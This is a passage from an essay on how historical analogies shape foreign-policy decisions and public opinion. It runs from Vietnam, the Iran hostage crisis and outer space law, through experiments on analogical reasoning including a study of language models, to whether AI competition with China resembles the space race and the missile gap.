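| Stakes | High: the containment of communism | Very high: a later and larger war | Lower than the president's other advisers believed |
| Response | Send troops to defend the South | Stand firm now | Look for a way out |
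| Chances | Good, with enough force | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right, since it defends a victim | Right, since giving way would be shameful | Doubtful, since the United States would look like a colonial power |
| Dangers | China may enter if the United States goes too far | Few from acting, many from waiting | A long war and falling support at home |

On 27 July Johnson set out five options for the National Security Council. He could use the Strategic Air Command's bombers to force North Vietnam to submit, leave Vietnam, or carry on with the forces already there. He could also put the country on a war footing by asking Congress for large sums, calling up the reserves and declaring an emergency. He chose the fifth option, which was to give his commanders the troops they needed without those measures.

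The Munich analogy was an argument against leaving Vietnam or carrying on as before, but it gave no reason to prefer one form of escalation to another. The Dien Bien Phu analogy favoured leaving. Khong argues that the Korean analogy fits the actual choice more closely, because it made intervention seem necessary and likely to succeed but also made too much force seem dangerous. MacArthur's advance had brought China into the Korean War in 1950, so heavy bombing or an invasion of North Vietnam looked reckless. The Korean analogy thus helps explain both why the United States intervened in Vietnam and why it fought under self-imposed limits.

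Johnson's advisers heard objections to their analogies. In a memorandum of October 1964, Ball listed reasons why South Vietnam was not Korea. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea but not of South Vietnam. South Korea's government had been stable, while South Vietnam's governments kept falling. The Korean War had begun with an open invasion by a regular army, whereas North Vietnam was infiltrating men slowly. Ball was checking whether the conditions behind the earlier success were present in Vietnam, much as a problem-specific comparison requires. He also used Korea to support his own case, showing Johnson a chart on 21 July 1965 of how American support for that war had fallen as casualties rose.

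On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memorandum asking whether France's position in 1954, when it lost at Dien Bien Phu, was a useful analogy for America's in Vietnam. He thought it was not, partly because the French public had turned against its war, while most Americans still supported theirs. That was true at the time, but French opinion had soured during a long war, and American opinion later did too, partly because of Bundy's own policy.

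### Did the analogies cause the choice?

Many scholars doubt that analogies have this much influence. Leaders may choose a policy for other reasons and then pick a historical lesson to win support for it. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes this as reasoning in reverse.

*Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) tested whether analogies shaped the positions that members of the American Congress took on Iraq's occupation of Kuwait during the Gulf crisis of 1991. Munich was used to argue for confronting Iraq, while Vietnam was used to argue for caution. Taylor and Rourke found that ideology and party determined members' positions and that analogies were mostly justifications added afterwards.

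This is good evidence about Congress, but it doesn't refute Khong. Members of Congress speak for the record and have parties to please, so a public debate is where we would most expect them to use analogies only for rhetoric. Ideology may also include lessons from past events. If Vietnam made a senator wary of foreign wars, a statistical analysis would attribute the senator's vote to ideology and miss the influence of Vietnam.

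Mumford argues that analogies have become more ideological since the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush called the terrorists "heirs to fascism" in December 2001 and said that nobody could appease them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents predicted another Vietnam. In 2007 Bush used the Vietnam analogy himself, telling veterans that withdrawal from Iraq would be more dangerous than withdrawal from Vietnam because this enemy would follow the Americans home. Because Vietnam could be used to argue both for leaving Iraq and for staying, the analogy is unlikely to have settled the question for anyone.

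Mumford's examples are good evidence that politicians use history this way, but they don't show a trend, because he has no count of earlier cases to compare them with. He himself describes Eden's 1956 letter as a deliberate attempt at persuasion.

His article also contains evidence for the other view. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, at a private meeting on the day after the attacks Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he thought was the wrong analogy. He was thinking about Vietnam and wanted to prepare the public for a long war. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, remembered Vietnam as a war without a coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, remembered its pauses in bombing and wanted none. The same administration could therefore use some analogies, such as Vietnam, to work out what to do and others, such as Hitler, to persuade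 people in speeches.

Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two apart.

| Evidence | If the analogy shaped the choice | If it only justified the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials use it before they settle on a policy | Officials use it once they have settled |
| Audience | It comes up in private as well as in public | It comes up mainly in speeches and interviews |
| Detail | It accounts for the form of the policy, including its limits | It would suit several policies equally well |
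| Earlier views | Some people reach conclusions that their party or job would not predict | Party or job predicts both the analogy and the choice |

Khong's records most clearly establish that officials didn't use analogies only for public relations. Lodge invoked Munich in a closed meeting, and officials who privately thought history irrelevant would have had little reason to write each other memoranda about France in 1954. But private talk can still be advocacy. Lodge wanted to win an argument in front of the president, and Munich was a powerful example to use, so we can't tell from the records what convinced Lodge himself.

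It is harder to show that an analogy came early enough to influence a decision. Logevall (2004) argues in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* that Johnson's options had already narrowed drastically by July 1965. The air campaign was months old, troops were on the offensive, and Johnson had staked his own credibility and his party's on the outcome. If so, an analogy voiced in July came too late to explain much, and the decisions of February and March matter more. Duffy (2001) argues more broadly in *Give Structure Its Due* that studies of how leaders interpret events can easily underestimate the constraints on those leaders. Khong replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that scholars should show how leaders and constraints shape each other.

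Khong's best argument rests on the details of the policy, but these too have a rival explanation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* explains Johnson's conduct mainly by his passion for domestic policy. His bill to subsidise rents for needy families had almost failed on 30 June, and the bills on voting rights and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, were due for final negotiation in Congress at the end of July. With these bills pending, he had reason to avoid both a humiliating retreat and a highly public mobilisation.

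The decision not to mobilise is a useful test, because Truman had called up reserves and declared a national emergency during the Korean War. An official who copied Korea would have done the same, and Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, did recommend calling up reserves. Johnson refused. He said he didn't want to provoke China or the Soviet Union, which fits Khong's account, but concern for his bills in Congress explains the refusal at least as well. Korea better explains why he ruled out invading the North. Even there, officials were predicting China's actions from what China itself had done in a similar position fifteen years earlier, which is stronger evidence than most analogies provide.

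A similar problem affects other cases. Hehir (2006), in *The impact of analogical reasoning on US foreign policy towards Kosovo*, argues that analogies, including ones with the Balkans' part in earlier wars, helped make a diplomatic settlement impossible in 1999 by convincing American negotiators that only force would stop the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević. But the negotiators had also dealt with Milošević during the war in Bosnia a few years before, and could have reached the same view from his record alone.

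### Situations that seem to have no precedent

Officials can draw on history even when a situation seems new. In *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations*, Houghton (1996) studied the Iranian hostage crisis. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the new revolutionary government backed them instead of removing them. Many of those involved thought the situation was unique, but Houghton found that President Carter's advisers still used a wide range of analogies to understand what was happening and to propose solutions.

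Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wanted to negotiate and wait. He thought of Angus Ward, an American consul whom Chinese communists detained in 1948 and released the next year, and of the *Pueblo*, a navy ship whose crew North Korea held for eleven months in 1968. Johnson had sent Vance to South Korea during the *Pueblo* crisis, the kind of first-hand experience that Jervis thought influential. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, looked to Entebbe in Uganda, where Israeli commandos had rescued hostages from an airport in 1976. The American rescue attempt of April 1980 ended in the Iranian desert with eight servicemen dead. Vance, who had opposed it, resigned. Iran released the remaining hostages alive in January 1981.

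Other officials had drawn the opposite conclusion from the *Pueblo*. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, President Ford and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, saw another attempt to humiliate the United States and wanted to avoid long negotiations like Johnson's. They sent in the military. The crew came home, but more servicemen died than there were hostages. Ford and Vance agreed about the facts of the *Pueblo* but disagreed about whether eleven months of waiting had been a failure or had been justified.

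Houghton suggests that people find analogies for new situations in two ways. They may combine partial analogies, using each for one aspect of the problem, or they may describe the problem so that it overlaps more with an analogy they already favour. The second is riskier because the similarity then comes partly from the description. In the Iran hostage crisis, describing the task as "rescue from a hostile country" made Tehran sound like Entebbe, but commandos could land at Entebbe's airport, while the embassy in Tehran was in the middle of a large city far from the sea.

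The other side also has its own history. Lynch (2002), reviewing Houghton's later book *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis*, notes that the crisis perplexed decision-makers on all sides. The Americans were thinking about Uganda and North Korea, while many Iranians remembered 1953, when the United States helped to overthrow their prime minister and restore the shah's power. When Carter admitted the exiled shah for medical treatment in 1979, they feared the United States would do the same again.

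### Early law for outer space

Governments faced a more lasting novelty when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. No law established whether a country could send an object over another's territory at that height. The political scientist M. J. Peterson studied what followed in *The Use of Analogies in Developing Outer Space Law* (1997), which treats analogy as a way for governments to reason together in negotiations, as well as a way for individual leaders to reason.

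Airspace and the high seas suggested opposite rules for satellites. A state owns the airspace above its territory, and foreign aircraft need permission to enter it. If space was like airspace, every satellite was trespassing over dozens of countries on each orbit. Nobody owns the high seas, and ships of all countries may cross them, so satellites could pass freely if space was like the high seas. Antarctica offered a third model after 1959, when a treaty reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and allowed countries to inspect each other's stations.

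The main rules of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 resemble those of the high seas. All states may explore and use space, and none may claim any part of it. A spacecraft stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, as a ship does. The treaty's ban on military bases on the moon and its provision for visits to other countries' stations there are closer to the Antarctic model. Negotiators therefore borrowed individual rules from both models and did not have to decide which one fit space better.

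Here too, it is hard to tell whether the analogy shaped decisions or only justified them. The United States and the Soviet Union were at first the only countries launching satellites, and both gained from free passage. The Soviet Union objected to American spying from orbit for some years, until it had spy satellites of its own. In 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit directly above them. Their claim resembled the older one to airspace, and the states with satellites ignored it. Interests seem to have decided which analogy won, but the winning analogy still supplied ready-made rules on matters such as registration, where governments had no strong interest in any particular rule.

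People can also keep using an early analogy after the facts behind it have changed. Advocates of space weapons have cited "freedom of the seas" to defend American dominance in orbit, although ocean law has increasingly restricted that freedom since 1945. Mendenhall (2018) argues in *Treating Outer Space Like a Place* for rejecting analogies with other domains and regulating space according to its own features. That was difficult in 1957, when people knew little about those features. Officials writing the first rules for AI are in a similar position, except that companies were selling the technology to the public before negotiations began.

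### How much weight the research can bear

The cases are few. Khong's book explains one set of decisions in great depth, and Houghton's article covers one crisis. Such studies can show that an analogy fits a choice and that people voiced it at the time, but not how often analogies change decisions or whether Johnson would have stayed out of Vietnam if the Korean War had never happened.

Scholars have also tended to study disasters. The Vietnam War influenced May's work, and Suez and the Iranian rescue attempt attract attention because they failed. To learn whether analogies make decisions worse, a researcher would need a sample that included successes, decisions in which officials used no analogy, and cases in which someone raised an analogy and the group dismissed it. Nobody has a full list of these, and dismissed analogies often leave no record. The experiments in the next section avoid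 this problem by randomly assigning analogies to participants, though the participants are rarely officials.

Hindsight affects judgments about whether leaders used history well. The usual example of good use is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on Soviet missiles. He worried about blundering into war as Europe had in 1914, and about launching a surprise attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor. Khong calls this a happier instance of learning from the past. Kennedy's choice looks wise because the crisis ended peacefully, but a blockade could also have led to war. Historians might then have blamed him for letting 1914 make him timid.

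Another difficulty is that participants' memories are less reliable than minutes written at the time, though minutes record only what people chose to say. Houghton interviewed Vance, Brzezinski and others in 1994 and 1995, about fifteen years after the rescue attempt, when they knew how it had ended. Ball told Khong in 1986 that he had been the first to raise the Pearl Harbor objection in 1962, a claim that reflects well on him and is hard to check.

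Finally, the findings may not generalize. Inboden (2014) agrees that policymakers often misuse history but argues that they use it in more ways than critics assume, of which prediction is only one. Research described in Junotane's *Do Analogies Steer South Korea's Foreign Policy* suggests that famous "global" analogies such as Munich influence South Korean officials much less than local ones drawn from their own experience. Similarly, according to notes from a 1989 leadership meeting in China, Deng Xiaoping compared the students demanding democracy to the rebels of the Cultural Revolution, whose chaos he had lived through, before he had the movement crushed. American research may therefore be a poor guide to which past events Chinese officials think of when making decisions about AI.

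## What do experiments show about how analogies change judgement?

In an experiment, one randomly chosen group gets an analogy and another doesn't, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the analogy must be the cause. But these experiments aren't very realistic, since most participants spend only a few minutes on a problem with nothing at stake.

### Noticing that an old case applies

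The best-known experiments use a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy it but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether a war story would help people find this solution. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress where many roads meet, but mines on the roads will explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups that take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

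In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the puzzle. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 found the answer. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint found it, and probably just one of those had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the students without a hint remembered the solution but didn't think to use it.

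Another experiment made the link easier to spot by leaving out the irrelevant stories. Of 37 students, 43% found the answer before any hint and 76% had found it by the end. Starting on the puzzle before reading the story did not change how many saw the connection. Bauernschmidt later repeated the basic experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

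The groups were small and there was only one puzzle, but the gap between 11 in 12 and 3 in 15 is very wide. It suggests that officials who know a lot of history may still fail to think of the most useful case. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) reviews research finding that the cases people think of depend heavily on surface similarity. Once two cases are side by side, people are much better at comparing their causes. This is more hopeful than Ernest May's view, because on this account much of the trouble lies in finding cases, and others can help with that. But in politics the help often comes from an advocate who has picked the case to win the argument.

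### What an analogy adds and what it crowds out

Gick and Holyoak also varied how closely the story matched the puzzle. This time, everyone who read a story was told it might contain a hint and could look back at it. One group read about the attack on the fortress. A second group read about a general who must stage a parade for a dictator and have the whole country see it. He also sends small groups down every road to the fortress, but he isn't trying to overcome anything. A third group read no story. The table shows the results for 142 students.

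| Story | Found the converging-rays answer, in full or in part | Average number of other ideas | Suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the fortress | 76% | 1.17 | 2% |
| Parade | 49% | 1.40 | 16% |
| None | 8% | 2.12 | 28% |

The parade story helped fewer people than the attack story. Both have the same roads and troop movements, but the army divides for a different reason in each. This supports the view that structural similarity matters, although even a partial match was far better than none.

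The last two columns show that people who had a story in front of them came up with fewer ideas of their own, and that the better the story worked, the more it displaced one whole family of alternatives. This did little harm here because the story pointed to a good answer, but someone choosing a policy for AI doesn't know in advance whether a story will do that.

People carry over bad ideas too. In a further experiment, 45 students first came up with their own ways for the general to take the fortress. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That treatment would fail because the healthy tissue would absorb as much radiation as the tumour. This evidence is weaker because the students chose their own solutions to the first problem and were told to write down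 even ideas they later rejected.

### Irrelevant likenesses

If surface features affect which case comes to mind, they may also affect what people decide. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what should be done. Some students read a description with incidental reminders of the Second World War, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam. The reminders had no bearing on the crisis, but they influenced the students' recommendations.

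The same article reports two studies of people judging in their own field. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The samples are small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the comparison influenced the coaches' ratings even though coaches know much more about players than students know about war.

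### Who plays which part

President George H. W. Bush's supporters likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak used the 1991 Gulf War to study what else people thought followed from that comparison. On the first two days after the war began, they told students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to name the closest Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush.

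Of the 122 students who attempted this, 41 couldn't or wouldn't find a match for Bush, the United States or both. The main analysis uses the 42 who gave a full and recognisable set of answers. Twenty-one of them matched Bush to Franklin Roosevelt and the United States to itself, and 13 matched Bush to Winston Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only 8 matched Bush to the leader of one country and the United States to another country. The students' other answers varied with these choices. Among those who matched the United States to itself and gave a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. None of those who had matched the United States to Britain also matched Saudi Arabia to Britain, and most chose France.

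Spellman and Holyoak explain this with a computer model in which every possible match supports some matches and competes with others. "Bush is Churchill" supports "America is Britain", which competes with "Saudi Arabia is Britain". The model settles on the set of matches that fits together best. Two quite different sets can both be stable, much as a line drawing of a cube can be seen in two orientations.

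A second experiment showed how easily the choice between them can be influenced. Another 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Among those who gave one of the two matching pairs, 11 of the 12 who had read about Roosevelt and American supplies cast Bush as Roosevelt and the United States as itself. Of the 13 who had read about Churchill and Britain's war, 11 cast Bush as Churchill and the United States as Britain. Histories written to produce a mixed answer, such as Churchill with the United States, mostly failed to do so. Overall, 88% of the 50 students with usable answers paired the leader with his own country.

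People can therefore agree that Saddam is Hitler and still disagree about other parts of the analogy, such as whether their own country is the early opponent or the late, decisive supplier. A speaker can settle that question for an audience by choosing which true facts to present. The experiments measured only how people matched the parts, not whether the match changed anyone's support for the war, so they can't support Spellman and Holyoak's suggestion that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy". Taylor and Rourke's study of Congress during the same crisis is evidence against that claim.

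### Choosing among several cases

Gick and Holyoak's experiments gave people at most one useful story and only one problem to use it on. A policymaker usually has several candidate cases and has to reject most of them. A 2026 paper in the management journal *Strategy Science*, *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, tests this kind of selection by comparing business students with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

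Participants read two stories and then faced one of two business problems. One story was the tumour puzzle with its solution. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. The tumour story fitted a factory's supply problem, which called for splitting and converging, as with the rays. The dolphin story fitted a problem about a staff training pilot, which involved survivorship bias. Each story was wrong for the other problem. Some participants were told that one of the stories could help. The participants were 199 students at a French business school and eight models, which produced 512 responses between them.

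The study uses two measures of how well people and models picked a story. Recall is the share of applicable cases in which the participant used the story. Precision is the share of uses that were correct. Someone who compares every case to Munich will have higher recall but lower precision than someone who mentions Munich only when the parallel is overwhelming.

| With a hint | Students | Language models |
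|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 9% (factory), 37% (training) | 60% or more for models that reason step by step; often less for the others |
| Recall | 20–40% | Close to 100% |
| Precision | 70–75% | Usually lower, but about 90% for some reasoning models |
| Typical mistake | Overlooking a story that applied | Using a story that didn't apply |

So the students missed good analogies and the models accepted bad ones. In some cases, though, the students were less cautious than the averages suggest. Without a hint, 4 of the 7 students who used the tumour story applied it to the wrong problem, although nobody misused the dolphin story.

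The models made two kinds of mistake. Simpler models tended to copy words from the tumour story, turning its "targeted beams" into "targeted training programs". Reasoning models more often produced a coherent but wrong argument. Several concluded that because the doctor had split one beam into many, the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department. This sounds sensible but doesn't address the actual problem, which was survivorship bias. An official might find this second kind of error harder to catch, because checking that the analogy rests on a causal story rather than a surface likeness wouldn't expose it. The official would also have to check that the causal story was true of the case.

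The article recommends that models suggest candidate analogies and people choose among them. It didn't test this arrangement, so we don't know whether people would reject a model's mistakes when they are fluently worded. The scores are also dated, because the models included GPT-4 and o3-mini, which are far behind those in use at the end of 2026. Even within the study, the reasoning models nearly matched the students on precision. The difference between missing cases and misusing them will probably still matter when the scores no longer hold.

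### Do lessons from history change predictions?

None of this shows whether an analogy changes what people expect from a real event. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested this in four experiments, reported in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*. The first two used the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had led to the Second World War. Others read that appeasement at Munich in 1938 had led to it. Then, in what they took to be a separate study, participants read a made-up news article that described American policy towards Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If the lesson carried over, those who had read about Versailles should have been more pessimistic about the uncompromising policy, and those who had read about Munich more pessimistic about the conciliatory one.

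On average, the lesson participants read did not sway them, either among 132 students in Belgium or among 392 adults in Britain. A pattern appeared only when the researchers accounted for how much participants said they knew about the news and Iran. Those who said they knew less leaned towards the lesson they had read, while those who said they knew more ignored it and, in the British sample, leaned slightly against it.

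In the third experiment, all the participants, who were mostly Belgian and French, read about American missile strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others that they had prevented something worse. The first group then expected Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State to be less successful, though they didn't think a terrorist attack on Italy was any more likely.

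Across all four experiments the average effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is close to zero. For less informed people it was 0.24, which researchers would normally call small. The effects may be small partly because the researchers presented the history and the news as unrelated, to avoid revealing what they were testing. Participants therefore had to make the connection themselves, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do.

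### Do analogies win support for a policy?

Politicians state the connection between past and present explicitly. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three preregistered survey experiments in which a fictional president did this for 4,444 Americans. Preregistered means that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards.

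Each participant read about a crisis in 2030 and the president's proposed policy: a strong military response to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a naval blockade over a Chinese base in Panama, or intervention to stop mass killing in Myanmar. Some participants also read that the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, using Munich for Taiwan, the Cuban missile crisis for Panama, and Bosnia for Myanmar. The facts and the policy were the same within each scenario. On average, the analogy raised by 7.4 percentage points the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. The effect generally held for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves.

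In a fourth scenario, the analogy had no clear effect. The president decided on a limited strike against Iran's nuclear sites and cited either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the government. Blair and colleagues think the analogy failed because it was a reason against an option he had rejected and did not directly support the one he chose. If they are right, the public does pay some attention to what an analogy implies.

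People also thought better of the president. The share who credited him with qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 percentage points, while the share who expected the policy to succeed rose by 7.8. An analogy may therefore appeal to people partly because it makes the speaker seem well informed, whether or not the comparison is good.

The 7.4 points come from comparing a president who gives an analogy with one who gives no reason. Real leaders nearly always give some reason, so the third experiment is more informative. It was again about Taiwan, and added a president who relied on his gut feeling and another who cited experts at the Defense and State Departments. Both reached the same conclusion about Chinese expansion as the president who used the Munich analogy. The analogy did better than gut feeling but no better than the experts. Historical analogies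 seem to persuade about as well as other respectable reasons.

Most earlier research found weak effects or none, as Blair and colleagues acknowledge. Barnes and Hicks (2022) studied the claim that a government must balance its budget as a household does, and Blumenau and Lauderdale (2024) compared many styles of political argument. In Chile, likening police violence to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined towards it. The type of issue may partly explain the difference. Most of the earlier work concerned domestic policy, on which voters have experience and settled opinions, whereas at the start of a foreign crisis they know little and depend more on what leaders tell them. That explanation fits the finding about less informed people and Iran, but nobody has tested it by running the same experiment on both kinds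 of issue.

### Comparisons for AI

Very few experiments have tested whether calling AI a race, or likening it to nuclear weapons, changes the policies people want. The experiments above used tumours, wars and factories, so their results may not apply to AI, though they give some grounds for a guess. Most people know little about AI policy, as they do about a new foreign crisis, so an explicit comparison from a trusted speaker might well change their views. The effect would probably be smaller when compared with that of a good argument that used no history.

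Cheng and colleagues came closest to direct evidence by collecting Americans' metaphors for AI, but they didn't test whether the metaphors change opinions about policy. People supplied their own metaphors, so if those who call AI a friend also oppose regulating it, either view may have shaped the other, or good experiences with a chatbot may explain both.

A proper test could copy the Taiwan experiment. Everyone would read the same facts about American and Chinese AI and the same proposal, such as more public money for compute. One group would also hear the president compare the situation to the space race, another would hear experts make the same case without the comparison, and a third would hear no reason for the proposal. All three groups need the same facts because people who say "we are in a race" usually also claim that China is close behind. If only one group read that claim, the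 experiment could not separate its effect from the effect of the metaphor.

### From students to senior officials

These findings may apply to officials as well as undergraduates. Blair and colleagues didn't test any officials, but they expect that political elites would respond much as their participants did. They cite Kertzer (2022), which found that experiments on the public tend to give similar results when elites take part. The football coaches show that analogies can sway professionals too. Experienced decision-makers tend to bargain more skilfully than students, but they are also more prone to overconfidence, which could make them less willing to give up a favourite analogy.

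Other differences between officials and experimental subjects could weaken or strengthen an analogy's effect. An official has weeks to decide, a staff, and colleagues who may object, as George Ball did over Vietnam. An official also has a career, a party and a past position to defend, which a student solving a puzzle about rays does not. Khong's archival work shows that officials use analogies in private, but it can't show how large the effect is, and we can't infer that from a 7.4-point shift among survey respondents.

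The findings about process are safer to generalise to senior officials than the percentages are. Failing to notice a useful case, or dropping alternatives once one has a story in mind, seems to come from ordinary memory and attention, and there is no obvious reason why senior officials would be exempt. The experiments on Iran suggest that knowledge of the subject is the most plausible protection. A diplomat with twenty years' experience of Iran may not be swayed by a remark about Munich, but on AI, many senior officials are closer to the less informed participants, however much they know about war or trade.

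The public is the right sample for testing whether an analogy helps leaders win the support they need to sustain a costly policy, and the survey experiments measure this directly. An adviser who privately thinks the space race is a poor guide to AI might still recommend mentioning it in a speech.

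## Is competition over AI like the space race?

American officials compare competition with China over AI to the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed to launch satellites and reach the moon. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, quoted in Asia Times' *Trump's AI Action Plan aims for global domination*, the administration wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that it and its allies had to win "just like we won the space race". A month earlier, a member of a House committee called AI the "space race of the 21st century", according to a congressional transcript (2025).

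The Action Plan borrows the urgency of the space race but not its method. NASA, a government agency, ran the moon programme with public money. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) describes the plan as a "low-regulation strategy" that helps big technology companies stay ahead of China. That may be the right policy, but the moon programme's success is weak evidence for it, because that programme was public.

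Another popular comparison is the "Sputnik moment". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones and seemed to have needed far less compute. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was less surprised. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost of AI had been falling for some time, and that many commentators "had missed many of the previous steps" and noticed this one because a Chinese company had taken it.

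### From Sputnik to the moon

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower was fairly calm. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and a Soviet satellite passing over the United States made it harder for Moscow to object to American ones. Congress and the press were more alarmed, partly because the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead. In December an American rocket rose about a metre and exploded on its launch pad. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and passed an education act that provided about $1 billion, much of it for science, mathematics and languages.

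Sputnik also made people believe in a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence agencies had too few photographs to contradict him. In August 1960, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 long-range missiles ready by mid-1961. The CIA expected about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

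The same month, an American satellite sent back its first usable film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. Kennedy's government knew the United States was well ahead but carried on with a build-up that eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

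In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a moon landing, because both countries would need a much bigger rocket for it, so the Soviet lead would count for little. In May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" by the end of the decade.

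The Apollo programme first landed people on the Moon in July 1969. It cost about $25 billion, or more than $250 billion in 2020 prices, and at the peak in 1966 NASA received over 4% of federal spending. For the first three years the United States was racing almost alone, because Soviet leaders didn't approve a landing programme of their own until August 1964. The Soviet moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

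Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon in 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on modest exchanges, such as weather data from satellites. They cooperated more closely after the moon landing. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, and Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since 2000.

### Barnhart on prestige

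The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart argues in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022) that prestige drove the space race. Prestige is the standing that a country gains when others recognise its achievements. It mattered a lot around 1960, when dozens of newly independent countries were deciding whether to follow the American or the Soviet model. A government that wants prestige will favour difficult projects that foreigners can easily see. It will want to come first, since few people remember who came second, and it may pay far more than a project's military or commercial value would justify.

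The records of the Apollo decision fit this argument well. In May 1961, the head of NASA and the secretary of defence advised Kennedy that people in space caught the world's imagination in a way that machines didn't. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space", and said that beating the Soviets was what justified the expense. Soviet leaders seem to have discovered the value of prestige by accident. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave Sputnik a short notice on the first day and most of its front page on the second, after editors saw the reaction abroad.

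Prestige explains less about the rest of the space programme. Long-range missiles and spy satellites had obvious military uses, and both governments would have built them even if they had brought no prestige. Apollo also brought contracts to many congressional districts, which helps explain why Congress kept paying for it.

### Where the comparison helps

The space race may help a little in understanding AI spending for prestige. Liu and Widder report that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. A government might also pay for a national AI model mainly so it can say it has one. One test is whether it would still want the model if no foreigner ever heard of it. But most of the money for AI comes from companies that expect to sell it, so prestige explains much less of the spending than it did with Apollo.

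The missile gap is a more useful analogy, because the causes of that mistake are present again. In 1960 the Soviet Union was secretive, people inferred a whole arsenal from one impressive launch, and some of the estimators stood to gain from high estimates. Today, Chinese and American AI companies both keep secrets. After DeepSeek released R1, people drew conclusions about a whole country from one model. Companies that want lighter regulation or public money benefit when officials believe China is close behind.

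Correcting a mistake about AI may be harder. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show how efficiently the engineers inside are using it. An analyst who had judged DeepSeek only by its chips would have underestimated R1.

Such errors could be dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In one essay, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive weapon might attack first.

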